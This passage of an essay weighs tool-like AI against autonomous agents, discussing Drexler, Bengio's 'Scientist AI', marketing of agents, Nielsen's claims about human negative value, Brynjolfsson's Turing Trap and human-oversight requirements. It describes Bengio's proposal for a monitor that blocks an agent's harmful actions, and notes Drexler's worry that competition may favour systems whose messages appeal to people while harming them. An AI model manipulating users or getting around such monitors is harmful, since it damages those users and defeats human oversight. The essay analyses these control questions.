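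He accepted Gwern's point about speed for decisions such as guiding a missile or trading shares, but argued that strategic decisions are different because people have time to think and the stakes are higher. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a hurried leader could still pick one from a short list. American nuclear strategy, for example, provides for very fast responses but took decades to plan.

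This is the best answer to Gwern's economic premise, and it resembles the way Shneiderman divides control of an airliner by time. But choosing from a list gives people control only if they can judge the options. Drexler also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people while harming them.

The AI market matches Drexler's vision only in part. Companies sell one general model for essays, code and holiday bookings, which is not what he pictured. But they also use separate programs to check its work, and he expected such independent checks to make AI safer.

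Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has revived the idea of an AI that doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" trained to explain the world, rather than to imitate or please people as current models are. One part would generate theories to account for the data. Another would use the theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. A researcher could ask whether a drug is likely to harm people with kidney disease, then ask for the reasons behind each step of the answer.

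Bengio and colleagues worry that a system can influence events just by answering questions, since an election forecast, for example, may affect how people vote. They therefore propose that the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set. This could work even if tools don't beat agents in the market, but it requires good estimates of rare events. If the limit is one in 10,000, developers would need a huge number of test cases to learn whether the estimates are right. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, but theirs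 is a research plan, which can't show how well such a system would compete with an agent.

### Selling software as staff

AI companies already advertise some products as workers. In 2024 Cognition introduced its coding agent, Devin, as "the first AI software engineer", and Artisan, which sells an automated sales representative, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". Salesforce calls its agents "digital labor". Microsoft chose the milder name "Copilot". Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, thinks that name is meant to soothe its business customers.

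Margaryan would reject the first kind of advertising, arguing that an agent must act with forethought and intention and reflect on what it does. A customer could agree with Margaryan and still buy the software, since it competes with an employee only on the finished work.

Advertising is a poor guide to what AI software does. In 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell AI agents really did, and that many of the rest had relabelled chatbots and older automation.

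Surveys of use are a better guide, though they go out of date quickly. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23 per cent of respondents said their organizations were scaling up an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent said they were experimenting. In any single department, such as marketing or IT, no more than about 10 per cent were scaling one up. Agents have improved and spread since then. Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of high costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. So companies feel the pressure Gwern described, but many were still finding out whether agents were worth the money.

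### When the person makes things worse

Nielsen (2025) argues in *When Humans Add Negative Value* that people increasingly lower the quality of an AI's work when they stay involved. He separates agency, such as deciding which video to make, from judgment, such as deciding how to make it. He expects people to keep agency for now but thinks their judgment is quickly losing its value.

In one of his examples, from the University of Virginia, doctors scored about 76 per cent on difficult diagnoses whether or not they had ChatGPT, while ChatGPT alone scored over 92 per cent. He also cites a 2025 OpenAI evaluation in which doctors could improve on the medical answers of an older model, but not on those of its successor a few months later. Both results fit the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that when an AI is better than people at a task, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone.

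However, the diagnosis study used written descriptions of patients, so the comparison left out the work of examining the patients and choosing which facts to include.

Nielsen's chess example is weaker. He says a team called ZackS won a 2005 tournament by always playing the computer's move. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, instead credited the two amateurs on the team with skill at directing several computers to examine positions deeply. Gwern also credits people in that period with choosing well among the moves that computers suggested, and thinks they became a liability only around 2007. On either account, people helped for some years before computers surpassed them.

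Nielsen's cost argument may matter more to companies. He imagines an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time at almost no cost, and a person and AI together that are right 96 per cent of the time but need 30 minutes of expensive labour per case. He says an organization would be right to automate. The person would prevent one error per 100 cases, or one for every 50 hours of work. That is far too much work to prevent a bad film recommendation, but it may be worth it to prevent a missed cancer.

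Nielsen also suggests that the AI mark the items it is unsure about, so that an analyst investigates only those. That would cut most of the 5,000 hours.

### The Turing Trap

Companies that cut jobs to save money may do well while their former employees do badly. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson examined this problem in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, named after Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's.

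Brynjolfsson argues that when AI extends what workers can do, employers still need them, so the workers can insist on a share of the gains. When AI imitates workers well enough to replace them, they lose that bargaining power, and wealth and political influence go to whoever controls the machines. He calls this a trap because people without power then have no way to improve their position.

He also thinks imitating human work is a poor way for a society to get rich. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the gains since then came from doing things nobody could do before. This argument is close to Shneiderman's case for supertools.

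Brynjolfsson says that engineers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to replace workers. American taxes, for example, fall more heavily on labour than on capital. A business that makes a billion dollars with a thousand employees generates payroll and income taxes that one that makes as much with no employees avoids.

But his argument doesn't show that tool-like designs protect workers. If a supertool lets one person schedule nurses' home visits for five towns, the other four schedulers may lose their jobs unless cheaper scheduling creates enough new work. Who gains depends on demand, wages and ownership as well as on who controls the software.

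### What could keep tools competitive

Companies usually have to pay for the harm their software does, so they have a reason to keep someone who can catch its mistakes. If that person doesn't catch them, a company may still keep an employee to absorb the blame, a role Nielsen calls a "liability sponge" and Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

Large customers can demand more than the law requires. The US government's 2025 rules for its own agencies require human oversight of AI in high-impact uses, such as decisions about benefits or medical care. A vendor could meet a loosely written requirement with just an approval button. A hospital or ministry could instead require undo, stop controls and readable logs in its contracts, along with tests of how staff perform when the software is wrong. Every bidder would then face the same costs, so no vendor could underbid the others by leaving these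 requirements out.

The preferences of users and customers also matter, though they don't always support Shneiderman's case for tools. Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked 1,500 American workers how much they wanted to be involved when AI agents helped with their tasks. In 47 of 104 occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership. Klarna, a payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting staff again so that customers could always reach a person.

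Such preferences may fade. Nielsen notes that buildings kept elevator operators long after elevators could run without them, because passengers felt safer with a person at the controls.

The last condition is that people still add something. They do when they know facts the software lacks, such as how a patient looked that morning, and often when a task has no single right answer. In late 2025, Nielsen still thought his videos were better when he worked on them with AI, but he doubted this would be true two years later. Even with better models, people will have to choose between competing goals. Scheduling software may predict exactly which patients will get a late visit, but the people who run the service still have to decide how much lateness is acceptable to save a nurse an hour's driving.
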